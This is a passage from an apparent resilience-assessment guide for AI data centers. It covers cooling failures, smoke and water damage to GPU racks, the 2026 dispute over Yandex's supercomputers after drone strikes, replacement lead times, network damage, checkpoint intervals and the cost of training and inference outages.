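| Chillers with cooling towers | The towers; the chillers are often indoors | A constant supply to replace what evaporates | Several minutes; the towers and their pumps have to run first |
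| Indirect free cooling | Fans and coils | Very little, unless the site sprays the coils on hot days | As soon as the pumps and fans run |
| Direct free cooling | Air intakes and exhausts | Little or none | As soon as the fans run, if the outside air is free of smoke |

Free cooling is the quickest to restart because it has no compressor. Whether a site can use it depends partly on how warm its coolant can be. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) describes an industry standard that sorts liquid-cooled sites into six classes by the maximum temperature of the water they supply, such as 17°C for W17 and 27°C for W27. Sites in the warmer classes can use free cooling for more of the year, but only if their chips and metal plates can tolerate the heat.

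Some data centers already cool their racks with outside air all year. Yandex planned to open one of more than 40 megawatts in 2026, according to Puzyrevskiy's *Infrastructure updates*. It is designed to use about 10 percent more electricity than its computers do. Outside-air cooling leaves less equipment to repair and puts less load on the generators, but it doesn't suit the densest GPU racks.

A free-cooled site with many fans spread across several areas can keep running at a lower load if it loses some of them. A site with a few large units in one yard is more likely to lose them together. Any screens around the units have to let enough air through.

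Cooling towers also need water. Removing 100 megawatts of heat by evaporation takes roughly 150 cubic meters of water an hour, so a reserve of 1,000 cubic meters would last less than seven hours. The assessor should check the water supply in the same way as the diesel supply, including whether the water pumps have backup power. Air-cooled chillers don't need this water, but the whole refrigeration machine sits outdoors.

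Cold weather gives a damaged site more cooling capacity, but if the pumps stop, plain water left in outdoor coils or towers can freeze and crack them. A site in a cold region needs antifreeze in its exposed pipes or a way to drain them quickly.

### What ordinary cooling failures show

In November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading for more than 10 hours on markets run by CME Group, the world's largest derivatives exchange. CyrusOne said staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The cooling system became overloaded and temperatures rose.

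Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* classifies the outage as a mechanical single point of failure, while CyrusOne blamed human error. Both explanations can be true, because one missed procedure can disable several towers at once, however many spares the site has. Dey (2025) reported for Reuters that the company later added backup cooling at the site.

AWS, a larger cloud company, had a similar problem six months later. At 7:20 p.m. Eastern time on May 7, 2026, several chillers failed together in one hall of an AWS data center in northern Virginia, according to Coinbase's *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026). The racks shut down to protect themselves, and nearly all trading on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had stopped by 7:48.

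Restoring the cooling took much longer. Just after 11 p.m., AWS said progress was slower than it had expected, according to Network World's *AWS hit by US-East-1 outage after data center thermal event* (2026). AWS's status messages show that it got more cooling running and then brought some racks back by 1:11 a.m. It didn't fully restore the cooling until early the next afternoon, according to Zerotech Blog's *Amazon reveals the cause of the May 2026 AWS outage* (2026). Amazon had not said why the cooling fell behind when The Next Web reported on the outage.

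Coinbase's services were unavailable or degraded for about eight hours, and some of its systems took another 12 to recover. The outage is a poor measure of how long the cooling repair took, because software faults prolonged it and trading resumed before the cooling was back to normal. AWS's repair time is more useful to an assessor. AWS took most of a day to restore cooling in a building that nobody had attacked, with staff free to enter and the region's other zones still working. Repairs after a strike would probably take much longer.

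Hot weather makes failures like these more dangerous because chillers have less spare capacity. In June 2026, chillers failed at the data center of Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England, during record heat. The hospital lost some digital services and had to postpone appointments and procedures, according to ServerNews (2026). An assessor should therefore judge spare cooling by the hottest days of the year, when losing even one unit may force the site to reduce its load.

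### How often cooling causes outages

Cooling ranked second to power as a cause of significant outages in Uptime Institute's 2026 survey and in the one before.

| Survey year | Power | Cooling | Operators who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45% | 14% | 96 |
| 2026 | 56% | 13% | 85 |

The 2025 figures come from *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026). Cooling's share represents only about a dozen operators each year, so the small drop isn't meaningful. Uptime Institute thinks the rise for power may be a return to the usual level after an unusually low year.

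Power and cooling failures are also harder to separate than the percentages make it seem. AWS described its Virginia outage as a loss of power during a "thermal event", but Coinbase traced it to failed chillers. Operators could also report a power fault that stops the pumps as either a power failure or a cooling failure.

These figures are a weak guide to AI sites. Only about one in seven operators in the 2026 survey had any racks above 50 kilowatts, so most answers describe equipment that heats up far more slowly than a GPU rack. Uptime Institute says the causes of failure at large AI training sites are not yet well understood, and it expects cooling risks to become more complex as racks get denser.

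### Replacing chillers and renting temporary cooling

Average lead times are widely published for transformers but not for chillers. *Annual outage analysis 2026* reports a global shortage of critical data center equipment, naming generators, transformers, switchgear and UPS systems, but gives no waiting time for chillers. An assessor should ask the manufacturer for a dated quote that covers delivery, installation and testing, and should not assume that a chiller will arrive sooner than a transformer.

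Some owners have turned to second-hand equipment or suppliers with no track record in data centers, and Uptime Institute believes this has contributed to several failures. It is safer to keep spare fans, pump motors, electronic drives and control boards, which are small enough to store in a different place from the machines they fit. Technicians can use them to repair a lightly damaged chiller in days, but not one that has burned.

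Owners can also rent temporary chillers and cold storage units from the British company Aggreko, which can combine them with batteries, according to Data Centre & Network News' *Extreme weather prompts revision of cooling strategies*. The article gives no capacities or delivery times, and it mostly presents rental as a way to get through heat waves and equipment failures. After attacks on several sites, data centers and hospitals might all want the same machines.

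The amount of equipment needed also limits rental. If each hired chiller removed 1.5 megawatts of heat, a 10-megawatt hall would need seven and a 100-megawatt site would need 67. The seven would together draw roughly 3 megawatts of electricity, which the site's damaged power system might not be able to supply. A site with warm-water racks may be able to hire simple fan-and-coil units instead, which use much less power.

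Rented equipment is only useful if the site can connect it. Before an emergency, the operator should install pipe and cable connections well away from the permanent chillers and keep a clear area that trucks can reach. It should also agree on terms with a rental company and find out which other customers have priority. Until the equipment arrives, the operator can run only as many racks as the remaining cooling can support.

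## Checking the GPU racks for damage and replacement time

Even at a site with power and cooling, smoke, water or a leaking pipe can ruin racks that no drone or missile hit. The assessor therefore has to estimate how many racks would restart after an attack, how many would need cleaning and how many the operator would have to replace.

### How computers fail without a direct hit

Smoke can do damage far from the fire that produced it. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, and the conductors on a server's circuit boards are so close together that soot particles can bridge them and cause short circuits. The science news site T-invariant explains this in an article that Meduza republished in English as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Smoke is also corrosive. Burning cable insulation often gives off hydrogen chloride, which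 forms hydrochloric acid in moisture. A server that passes a test the day after a fire may therefore fail weeks later.

Damp air speeds up corrosion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) cites an experiment in which zinc corroded about nine times faster at 95 percent relative humidity than at 75 percent, at the same sulfur dioxide level. A hall with a hole in its roof and no working air conditioning can quickly become that humid, so staff may need to dry the air before cleaning.

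Sites with direct free cooling are the most exposed to smoke, because their fans pull outside air through the servers. Filters stop some of the soot, but how much depends on their type and condition. Staff can close the air intakes, but the servers then lose their cooling and have to shut down within minutes. Liquid-cooled racks without fans draw in much less smoke, although soot can still settle on them.

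Water from sprinklers or fire hoses can short-circuit a board that has power. A board without power is more likely to survive if staff dry it soon. *Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE), Far Detector Technical Design Report, Volume III* (2020) describes two precautions for the electronics of a large American physics experiment. The sprinklers release water only if a sensor detects smoke and heat also opens a sprinkler head, and a safety system cuts power to the racks before water flows. Neither precaution controls water from a fire hose. DUNE's computer room uses a fire-suppressing gas or chemical instead of water, but this works only in an enclosed room and would escape through a broken wall or roof.

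Vibration can loosen cables and connectors. Hard disks are especially sensitive to it because their heads float just above spinning platters. In 2016, the noise of a gas fire-suppression test damaged dozens of hard disks at an ING Bank data center in Bucharest. GPU servers mostly use solid-state drives, which have no moving parts, but the cluster may store training data or older checkpoints on hard disks.

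Vibration or falling debris can also strain the joints in coolant pipes. The coolant in AI racks is mostly water, so a leak can damage electronics much as water from a sprinkler can. Staff should keep the racks off and pressure-test the pipes before restarting the pumps.

A sudden power loss usually does the least physical harm. The chips lose any work since the last checkpoint, and some files may be incomplete. A few disks and power supplies that had run for years may not restart, so it helps to have spares.

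### What staff can clean and how they test it

Contaminated equipment should stay switched off until someone has inspected it, because soot that could have been cleaned off can cause permanent damage once the power is on. Technicians can swab the boards and have a laboratory measure the salts and acids in the samples. The results show which racks need cleaning, including some that look clean.

*The SNO+ Experiment* (2021) describes how physicists restored circuit boards that had corroded in a Canadian mine. They removed excess heat-conducting paste, cleaned the boards with ultrasound in a liquid bath, baked them at 80°C for two hours and tested each one before putting it back. Hydrogen sulfide in the mine air typically took years to make boards fail, while a fire can leave far more contamination in an hour. The case is therefore good evidence that corroded boards can be saved, but not that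 a smoke-damaged GPU rack can be. Ultrasound can also harm some components, so the manufacturer should approve the method.

Without the manufacturer's approval, a cleaned rack may run well but no longer qualify for warranty repairs or spare parts. The operator should settle this with the manufacturer and the insurer before an emergency.

A fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon gives a better idea of how long recovery takes. On September 26, 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire while workers were moving them, and the fire took about 22 hours to put out. It destroyed 96 government computer systems, but 709 went offline, many because staff shut them down when the cooling failed. Servers in a neighboring room escaped the flames but needed about two weeks of cleaning. By then, only about a third of the 709 systems were working again, and the last ones took well over another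 month to restore.

For every system that burned at Daejeon, more than six others stopped. Once the fire was out, the government had free access to the building and no reason to fear an attack, advantages that a site in a war zone would not have.

Cleaning time depends mainly on the number of servers and how many a team can clean and test each day. A hypothetical site with 4,000 contaminated servers and a team that finishes 50 a day would need 80 days. The operator should first clean a small sample and run it at full load for a week or more. If many of those servers fail, it is better to order replacements immediately than to find out after 80 days of cleaning.

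### The dispute over Yandex's supercomputers

Three supercomputers that Yandex used to train AI models were at two of the data centers that drones struck in October 2026. They are the best-known AI machines at any site attacked that year, and accounts of their condition conflict.

They are small by current standards. Chervonenkis, the largest, has 199 servers with 1,592 NVIDIA A100 chips and draws 583 kilowatts, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*. Three of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks would draw more. Galushkin has 136 servers with 1,088 A100 chips, according to Centrum.cz's Czech article *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*.

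| Who | When in October | What they had to go on | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | 8 | Reports of a massive fire at Sasovo | The machines there had a low chance of survival |
| Journalists with satellite images | Mid-month | Views of the buildings from above | Parts of both sites were badly damaged |
| T-invariant's four specialists | 15 | The fires and the type of cooling | Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage |
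| Yandex | 26 | The machines themselves | All three were undamaged and had been moved |

Yandex's *energy efficiency* confirms that the company uses direct free cooling. The specialists reasoned that, because of this, smoke from the fires could have entered through the air intakes and left soot on the boards even if the flames never reached the racks. T-invariant concluded that cleaning could take months and replacing damaged NVIDIA chips could take years.

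The machines could have been damaged this way, but whether they were depends on which way the smoke blew, how well the filters worked and whether the fans kept running. Yandex had begun adding liquid cooling, which the specialists thought would protect the machines better, but they doubted Yandex had finished the work. CNews reported in June that the company was installing extra racks with liquid-to-air radiators. These release heat into the hall, so the hall still needs outside air.

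Other outlets repeated the story with less caution. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) stated as fact that soot had caused widespread short circuits, and said cleaning the servers could take up to half a year.

The satellite images are firmer evidence, but only of damage to the buildings. At Sasovo, they show holes and soot on part of the roof, and about a third of the building was damaged, according to 24 Kanal's *Повреждена треть здания* (2026) ("A third of the building is damaged"). At Vladimir, UNN's *Photos have emerged showing the aftermath of the strike* (2026) reported damage to at least half the buildings. Centrum.cz counted five damaged buildings out of nine and said both data halls were out of action, though that doesn't establish the condition of any particular rack.

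Yandex's statement of October 26 was its first comment on the machines since the strikes, according to Kommersant. The company said the machines would soon be running again and would still train language models. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках* (2026) adds that the three machines are separate clusters, which Yandex will place at different sites.

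Unlike outside observers, Yandex could inspect the machines, but it also had good reasons to reassure customers and investors and to deny Ukraine proof of a successful strike. It has, however, admitted other hardware losses. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "critical damage to equipment", along with customers' lack of backups, for the data it couldn't restore. According to Vedomosti, a Yandex executive said in December that engineers had needed to reassemble storage racks. These admissions make it less likely that Yandex was hiding all damage to its computers. They also confirm that the attacks ruined some equipment, even if the supercomputers were undamaged.

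The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Yandex might call a machine undamaged if it only needed cleaning. The statement came 18 days after the first strike. Cleaning all 335 servers in Chervonenkis and Galushkin by then would have meant finishing about 19 a day, which a large team could manage if the soot was light. The half-year estimate may have been for the tens of thousands of ordinary servers at the struck sites.

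The machines probably survived mostly intact. Yandex, the only party that had seen them, said so, and the case against its claim was an inference. But no outside inspection has confirmed the claim, and CNews noted that Yandex gave no date for restarting the machines. Moving them is weak evidence that they survived, since a company would also move damaged machines to repair them. A place in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers is also weak evidence, because the ranking can carry over old test results. A new performance test of all three machines would be much stronger evidence.

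For other sites, the dispute is a reason to check air intakes and filters. It doesn't show how often smoke destroys AI chips.

### What a GPU rack costs

NVIDIA doesn't publish a price for its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $50 billion to $60 billion, of which NVIDIA receives about $35 billion. NVIDIA's equipment would make up 58 to 70 percent of that cost, and computing's share would be higher still with storage and other companies' hardware included.

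Huang's figures also work out to $35 million of NVIDIA equipment per megawatt, so a rack that draws 227 kilowatts would cost about $8 million, including its share of the network. This is only a planning figure, because Huang was speaking before Vera Rubin racks went on sale and a site's power also runs its cooling. Analysts put the first Blackwell racks, which NVIDIA announced in 2024, at about $3 million each. An owner should use its own contract price, updated to what the same rack would cost today.

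At $8 million each, the 44 racks in a fully loaded 10-megawatt hall would cost about $350 million, while a large transformer costs a few million. The transformer may still take longer to replace, so the assessor should record cost and replacement time separately. The cost of the racks also affects what is worth protecting, since a smoke barrier or a better filter costs much less than a single rack.

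### Why replacements can take months or years

Even a buyer with the money for an urgent replacement may have to wait or persuade another customer to give up its place, because manufacturers promise much of their output to large customers in advance. A supercomputer specialist quoted in UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* said that funding and a global backlog for chips and other parts made such machines difficult to rebuild.

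Memory is one of the scarcest parts in 2026 because demand from AI data centers has outgrown supply. A Vera Rubin rack holds about 20 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to the GPUs, plus memory for its conventional processors. A shortage can therefore delay a rack even if the GPU chips are ready. It also makes ordinary servers and storage harder to replace.

The Insider (2026), citing Kommersant, reports an industry source's estimate that deliveries of Yandex's ordinary equipment could take up to six months. Other market participants said large volumes would be nearly impossible to obtain before the end of 2026. These estimates date from the days after the strikes, before Yandex had said how much it needed to replace, so they reflect market supply better than Yandex's actual recovery.

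Export controls can add years to the wait or rule out a legal purchase. Centrum.cz notes that US restrictions cover the A100 chips in Yandex's supercomputers, so the company couldn't legally buy an identical cluster at any price. Tom's Hardware suggested that Yandex would have to train future models on Chinese systems if it lost the machines. Sites in countries friendlier to the US may also need a US license for advanced chips. Their owners should check whether an existing license covers replacements, because a new application could take longer than building the rack.

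Newer racks may not work in an older hall. An owner who loses air-cooled A100 servers might have to install new pipes, pumps and electrical connections before the hall could take Vera Rubin racks. Second-hand A100 servers could be running sooner, even if they are slower and less efficient.

Once the racks arrive, technicians connect them to the power supply, clean and fill the coolant pipes, check for leaks and install the software. They then run each rack at full load to find faulty parts, and test the racks together in larger and larger groups. If they skip these tests, the failures may just happen during the first training run instead.

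Yandex's recovery suggests that installation can be quick in an emergency. The company opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, according to Vedomosti, though one of its executives said the preparation usually takes months. ServerNews reports that Yandex already had backup sites and that Russia's digital ministry helped it find more. An operator without spare space, equipment or government help would be unlikely to match that time.

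While it waits, an operator can make better use of the GPUs it still has. According to CNews, Yandex already had a system that used its servers to answer users' requests by day and switched some of the servers to training at night, when traffic is about a tenth as heavy. This can keep a smaller training job going but can't replace a cluster that was busy all day.

### How network damage can idle working GPUs

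A site may lose much more computing power than the damaged racks provided. Each Vera Rubin rack has its own switches, which link its 72 GPUs. A second network connects the racks, usually through several layers of switches and thousands of fiber-optic cables. Training needs both networks because the GPUs must keep exchanging results, so if one group stops, the others soon stall.

Large training jobs can be interrupted often, even without an attack. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Network switches and cables caused 35 of them. Meta restarted quickly because most faults affected only a few parts and the rest of the cluster was ready to continue.

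Larger damage has very different effects depending on where it falls. A hypothetical 100-megawatt cluster would have about 440 racks with 31,680 GPUs.

| What fails | GPUs still working | What the cluster can do |
|---|---|---|
| 44 racks in one hall | About 28,500 | Resume training at roughly 90 percent of its speed, if the software can use fewer GPUs |
| The switches that connect the halls | All 31,680 | Run separate, smaller jobs in each hall |
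| The switches that connect all the racks | All 31,680 | Run only jobs that fit in one rack |
| The storage that holds the training data and checkpoints | All 31,680 | Train only until the data already on the servers runs out, with no safe place to save progress |

The first case assumes that the missing racks didn't carry traffic for the remaining ones. Training software often divides the GPUs into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model, and a group stops if any of its racks is missing. If every group has racks in every hall, losing one hall stops them all until staff rearrange the job. Rearranging it may take hours if the operator has practiced, and much longer if the software has never run on a smaller cluster.

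A broken network disrupts inference less than training. A rack that holds a whole model can keep serving requests as long as it can still communicate with users. A site that can't resume training may therefore be able to switch its intact racks to inference, but only if it has a separate route to the outside world and a copy of the model on each rack.

The assessor should ask for a map of the network and mark the rooms where cables and switches come together. Switches that back each other up should be in separate rooms. The operator should store spare optical modules, cables and a few switches in another building, since they cost little compared with the GPUs that depend on them. A copy of the network settings and a record of which cable goes where should be kept there too. Without that record, technicians could spend days tracing thousands of connections, even if they had every part they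 needed.

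## Working out what an outage of a GPU cluster costs

In an outage, the owner loses computing time as well as any damaged racks. Computing time is usually measured in GPU-hours, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

An assessor should estimate brief interruptions and lasting outages separately. In a brief interruption, the GPUs are intact, and the owner loses only the time they spend restarting and repeating lost work. In a lasting outage, the cluster sits idle until someone repairs it, so the loss grows by the same amount every day. Better software can greatly reduce the cost of interruptions, but it does little to reduce the cost of an outage that lasts months.

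### Why one fault can stop a whole training run

One failed chip can stall a training run because the GPUs combine their results at every step. Each GPU computes changes to the model, called gradients, and none can start the next step until all the GPUs have finished combining them. Standard communication software also fixes the list of participating GPUs at the start, so after a failure the operator usually has to restart the whole job from its last checkpoint.

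*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a restart took Meta around 10 minutes on about 98,000 GPUs, even after a lot of work to speed it up. The system had to find replacement GPUs, reconnect all the others, load the checkpoint and get through a slow first step. Reconnecting took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. Meta used its own version of the connection software, and reconnecting may take other companies much longer. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which connecting only 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds.

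The 10-minute figure applies only if the building is undamaged. After a strike, the job can't restart until the power and cooling are working and staff have brought the racks back online in stages.

### How often to save a checkpoint

A restarted training run repeats everything it did since its last checkpoint. A fault can come at any point between two checkpoints, so on average the run loses half an interval of work. Saving more often reduces that loss, but the GPUs may have to pause for each save.

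Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, write the time lost per failure as:

lost time = (F ÷ C) × S + C ÷ 2 + R

F is the average time between failures, C the interval between checkpoints, S the pause for each save and R the restart time. The run saves F ÷ C times between failures, so (F ÷ C) × S is the total time it spends pausing. C ÷ 2 is the work it repeats. A longer interval means less pausing but more repeated work, and the total is smallest when the two are equal:

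C = √(2 × F × S)

J. W. Young published this result in 1974, and J. T. Daly refined it in 2006, so engineers call it the Young–Daly formula. With one failure an hour and a 30-second pause for each save, the best interval between saves is about 7.7 minutes. If the run saves mostly in the background and pauses for only one second, the best interval falls to 1.4 minutes.

Young's formula leaves out the restart time, which is fine if failures are rare. Daly's formula, as given in *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013), adds the restart time to F and the length of the save to the result. For a cluster that fails every 18 minutes, takes 10 minutes to restart and pauses for 30 seconds to save, the interval between saves is 4.2 minutes by Young's formula and 5.8 minutes by Daly's.

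Both versions assume that failures arrive at a steady average rate, but *PHOENIX* (2026) notes that in large clusters they can come in bursts. Strikes are so rare compared with ordinary faults that they hardly change F, so the risk of attack does little to justify saving more often. It is still a very good reason to keep copies somewhere else.

Many systems keep their newest checkpoints in the servers' own memory, which loses its contents when the power fails. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small, frequent checkpoints in memory for minor faults and copies full ones to remote storage in case the whole cluster goes down. After a site loses power, the run has to repeat all the work done since the newest surviving copy was saved. If a 100,000-GPU run sends a copy off-site once a day and loses everything on site, it repeats 12 hours of work on average, or 1.2 million GPU-hours.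 If every copy was in a building that burned, the owner has to restart the run from the beginning.

Saxena and colleagues also recommend keeping more than one checkpoint, because a run may save an error before anyone detects it. Numerical errors and silently corrupted data caused 37 interruptions in one Meta job with 32,000 GPUs, and some took days to trace. Chips that have overheated or been exposed to smoke might cause similar errors, so the operator should keep at least one checkpoint from before the incident.

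### How often large runs stop

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, 419 of them unexpected and 47 planned. There are newer figures from Meta's larger clusters and from the Chinese company ByteDance, whose results appear in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure for smaller jobs.

| GPUs in the job | Average time between interruptions | Time spent on useful training | Source |
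|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7.9 hours | Not given | *TrainMover* |
| 9,600 | Not given | 97% | *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| 16,384 | 2.8 hours | Over 90% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*; *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% (estimate) | Salpekar and colleagues |

The 44 percent figure assumes that the cluster fails every 18 minutes and spends 10 of those minutes restarting, which leaves 8 for training. The real share would be lower, because this leaves out the work that has to be repeated after each failure. At 44 percent, a 100,000-GPU run would lose about 121 million GPU-hours to ordinary faults over 90 days, more than half of what it would lose if the site were closed the whole time.

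The 18-minute figure is one company's experience, and it is worse than we would expect from Meta's smaller job. That job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At the same rate, a 100,000-GPU cluster with eight GPUs per server would stop about every 50 minutes.

These figures describe how parts fail in a working building, so they are little use for predicting site outages. Of the 678 interruptions that Meta classified on its 32,000-GPU job, faulty GPU memory caused 155 and the cooling system caused two. The list has no category for a loss of site power.

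### Pricing an interruption and a 90-day outage

Suppose a cluster of 100,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes an hour to restart after a short power cut. On average it also has to repeat 15 minutes of work, so each power cut loses 1.25 hours on every GPU, or 125,000 GPU-hours. A 90-day outage loses 90 × 24 × 100,000, or 216 million GPU-hours, as much as 1,728 short power cuts.

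A real cluster of this size should save checkpoints more often than every 30 minutes. But with one every four minutes, the interruption would still waste about 103,000 GPU-hours, because most of the loss is the hour spent restarting.

Rental prices can be used to estimate the dollar value of these hours. The cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $9.50 for a newer B300 since October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). AWS's hourly rate for a B300 reserved in advance rose to $14.04 in July, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026), though AWS was due to revise its prices in October.

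| Event | GPU-hours lost | H100 at $4.50 | B300 at $9.50 | B300 at $14.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption with a one-hour restart | 125,000 | $0.6 million | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Cooling failure lasting a day | 2.4 million | $11 million | $23 million | $34 million |
| 90-day outage | 216 million | $970 million | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |

These are list prices, which nobody pays when renting 100,000 GPUs. A better guide is a contract under which Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs, according to AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026). That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the 90-day outage would cost about $2.5 billion.

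Assessors should note the date of any price they use. Rents for NVIDIA's H200 rose 160 percent between January and October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, so an estimate based on January rents would now be far too low.

Rental value also leaves out some of the loss. The owner may owe customers compensation, and a company that sells its own AI services may earn much more from a GPU than the GPU would cost to rent. The electricity saved during an outage is worth little by comparison. Even in NVIDIA's newest racks, each GPU's share of the power is about 3.2 kilowatts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the owner saves roughly 32 cents an hour for each idle GPU.

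The outage may also last longer than ninety days. The AWS sites in the Gulf were still mostly offline after six months. If the outage lasted 128 weeks, the average wait for a large transformer, the cluster would lose about 2.2 billion GPU-hours, worth $20 billion at Nebius's B300 price. Moving the racks to another building would make sense long before then.

### What users see when inference loses capacity

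Inference restarts faster than training because it has no long calculation to resume. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a failed copy of a model can be running again in under a minute. The copy only has to load the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. This assumes a working GPU is available.

Lost inference is also harder to make up than lost training. The operator can redo lost training work a week later, but by then a customer whose request failed has probably gone elsewhere.

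If a provider's only site goes down, users get errors immediately. Suppose instead that a provider has four equal sites, which together can handle 100 units of work an hour and receive 85. If it loses one site, the other three can handle only 75 units an hour, so a backlog builds. After one hour, a new request would wait about eight minutes, and the wait would keep growing. Few people will wait that long for a chatbot, so the provider has to reject some requests, limit each customer's use or answer with a smaller model that needs fewer GPUs.

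AI companies already rationed computing power in 2026, when demand outgrew their supply of GPUs. Anthropic's service for software developers was available 98.95 percent of the time over 90 days that spring, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026). That is about 23 hours of downtime. Established cloud companies usually achieve 99.99 percent, which would be about 13 minutes over the same period. Some business customers moved to other providers. GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant, and users who reached them had to wait or choose another model. OpenAI decided to close its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for other products.

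Agents are more fragile than chatbots because they carry out a task in many steps and call the model repeatedly. If 1 percent of calls fail and the agent never retries, a task that needs 100 calls has a 37 percent chance of finishing. An agent that retries and saves its progress can get through a short outage, but a long one stops it along with everything else that uses the cluster.

### Why replacement GPUs may not be available

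An operator that loses a cluster can move the work to other GPUs only if it can find them, and few were spare in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how hard it was to rent a cluster. In March, Google told Meta that it couldn't supply all the capacity Meta wanted to buy for running Google's Gemini models. Google was itself short of capacity, which is why it rents from SpaceX. By December, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, was publicly asking to rent GPUs for inference, and wanted only machines that were already running, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*.

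There are some signs that the shortage is easing. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for NVIDIA's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10 percent in November. Musk said prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, where network speed matters less, but rising sharply for large, well-connected blocks. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks chipmakers may be overestimating future orders, even though supply still lags behind demand.

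An owner who lost 100,000 GPUs could perhaps rent 20 blocks of 5,000 in different places. Those would be good enough for most inference, but not for ordinary synchronous training, which needs a fast network between all the GPUs.

For a company with several sites, the most realistic reserve capacity is probably its own training cluster. The company can pause a training run and use those GPUs to serve customers. It still loses the GPU-hours, but its services keep running and the training can resume later.

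### What it takes to move a model

Copying the model is usually the easy part. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link would transfer in about 27 minutes. A training checkpoint is much larger because it also includes the records the optimizer uses to update each weight. At about 14 bytes per weight, it would take roughly three hours to transfer.

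The new site then needs GPUs with enough memory to hold the model, and software that works on that type of chip. Moving from NVIDIA's GPUs to Google's AI chips, for example, can take substantial rewriting and testing. The operator also has to send users' traffic to the new site and make sure it may legally process their data there. The site must be secure too, because anyone who steals the model's weights has the model. Musk asked for "good software and physical security" from any company offering GPUs.

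Customers can switch to a different model, but it may not do the job as well. Meta used Gemini to moderate content and detect scams because it was better at those tasks than Meta's own Llama models. When Google couldn't supply enough capacity, Meta moved moderation and other safety work to Muse Spark, a newer model of its own. A company without its own model would have to find another supplier and test the new model before trusting it with the same decisions.

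### Effects on work that depends on the cluster

Meta's experience is also good evidence of how a shortage affects a company's work. According to AI Central, the missing Gemini capacity disrupted several internal projects, and Meta told employees to use AI sparingly. A company hit by a sudden outage would have no time to ration its use this way.

Safety checks need special attention because the service they protect may keep running without them. If a social network runs on one cluster and its moderation on another, losing the moderation cluster could let scams through while everything looks normal to users. The operator should decide beforehand whether to pause the service, delay new posts or bring in human reviewers. The same applies to AI models that a company uses to monitor its other AI systems.

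The cost of an outage to the military is harder to judge. In exercises, the US military's Maven targeting system cut a 12-hour process to under a minute and let 20 people do work that had needed 2,000, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, which cites Army Times. If the military lost the computers running Maven and had no backup, it would need far more staff or far more time. There is no public evidence that this happened in the Gulf.

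The best evidence of how an outage would affect hospitals and governments comes from failures of ordinary computers, such as those in Portsmouth and Daejeon. An AI outage would do similar harm only where staff could no longer do their work without AI. An assessor can check this by asking each important customer how long it could manage without the model.

### Whether training across several sites helps

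Training across several sites could keep a run going after one site fails. Uptime Institute has dismissed this as a way to make training more resilient, at least with current model designs, but two results from 2026 make it look more feasible.

Meta divided its 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192 and spread the groups over four buildings. Each group had a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the other 11 continue, and the failed group catches up later by copying the model from a healthy one. Meta calculated that this would raise the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 percent.

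The 80 percent figure is somewhat optimistic because it assumes a total stall of about three minutes per failure, after two fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. The stalls Meta measured add up to nearly five minutes, which by the same formula gives about 72 percent, still a large improvement.

Meta could run only one short test at full scale, so it checked the effect on model quality with 256 GPUs. In that smaller test, losing up to three groups at once did no lasting harm. This is encouraging because losing one of Meta's four buildings would remove about three groups. But the longest failures tested lasted only 4,000 training steps, or about 22 hours at the large cluster's pace. The buildings are also close together, so damage to a shared substation or fiber route could stop them all.

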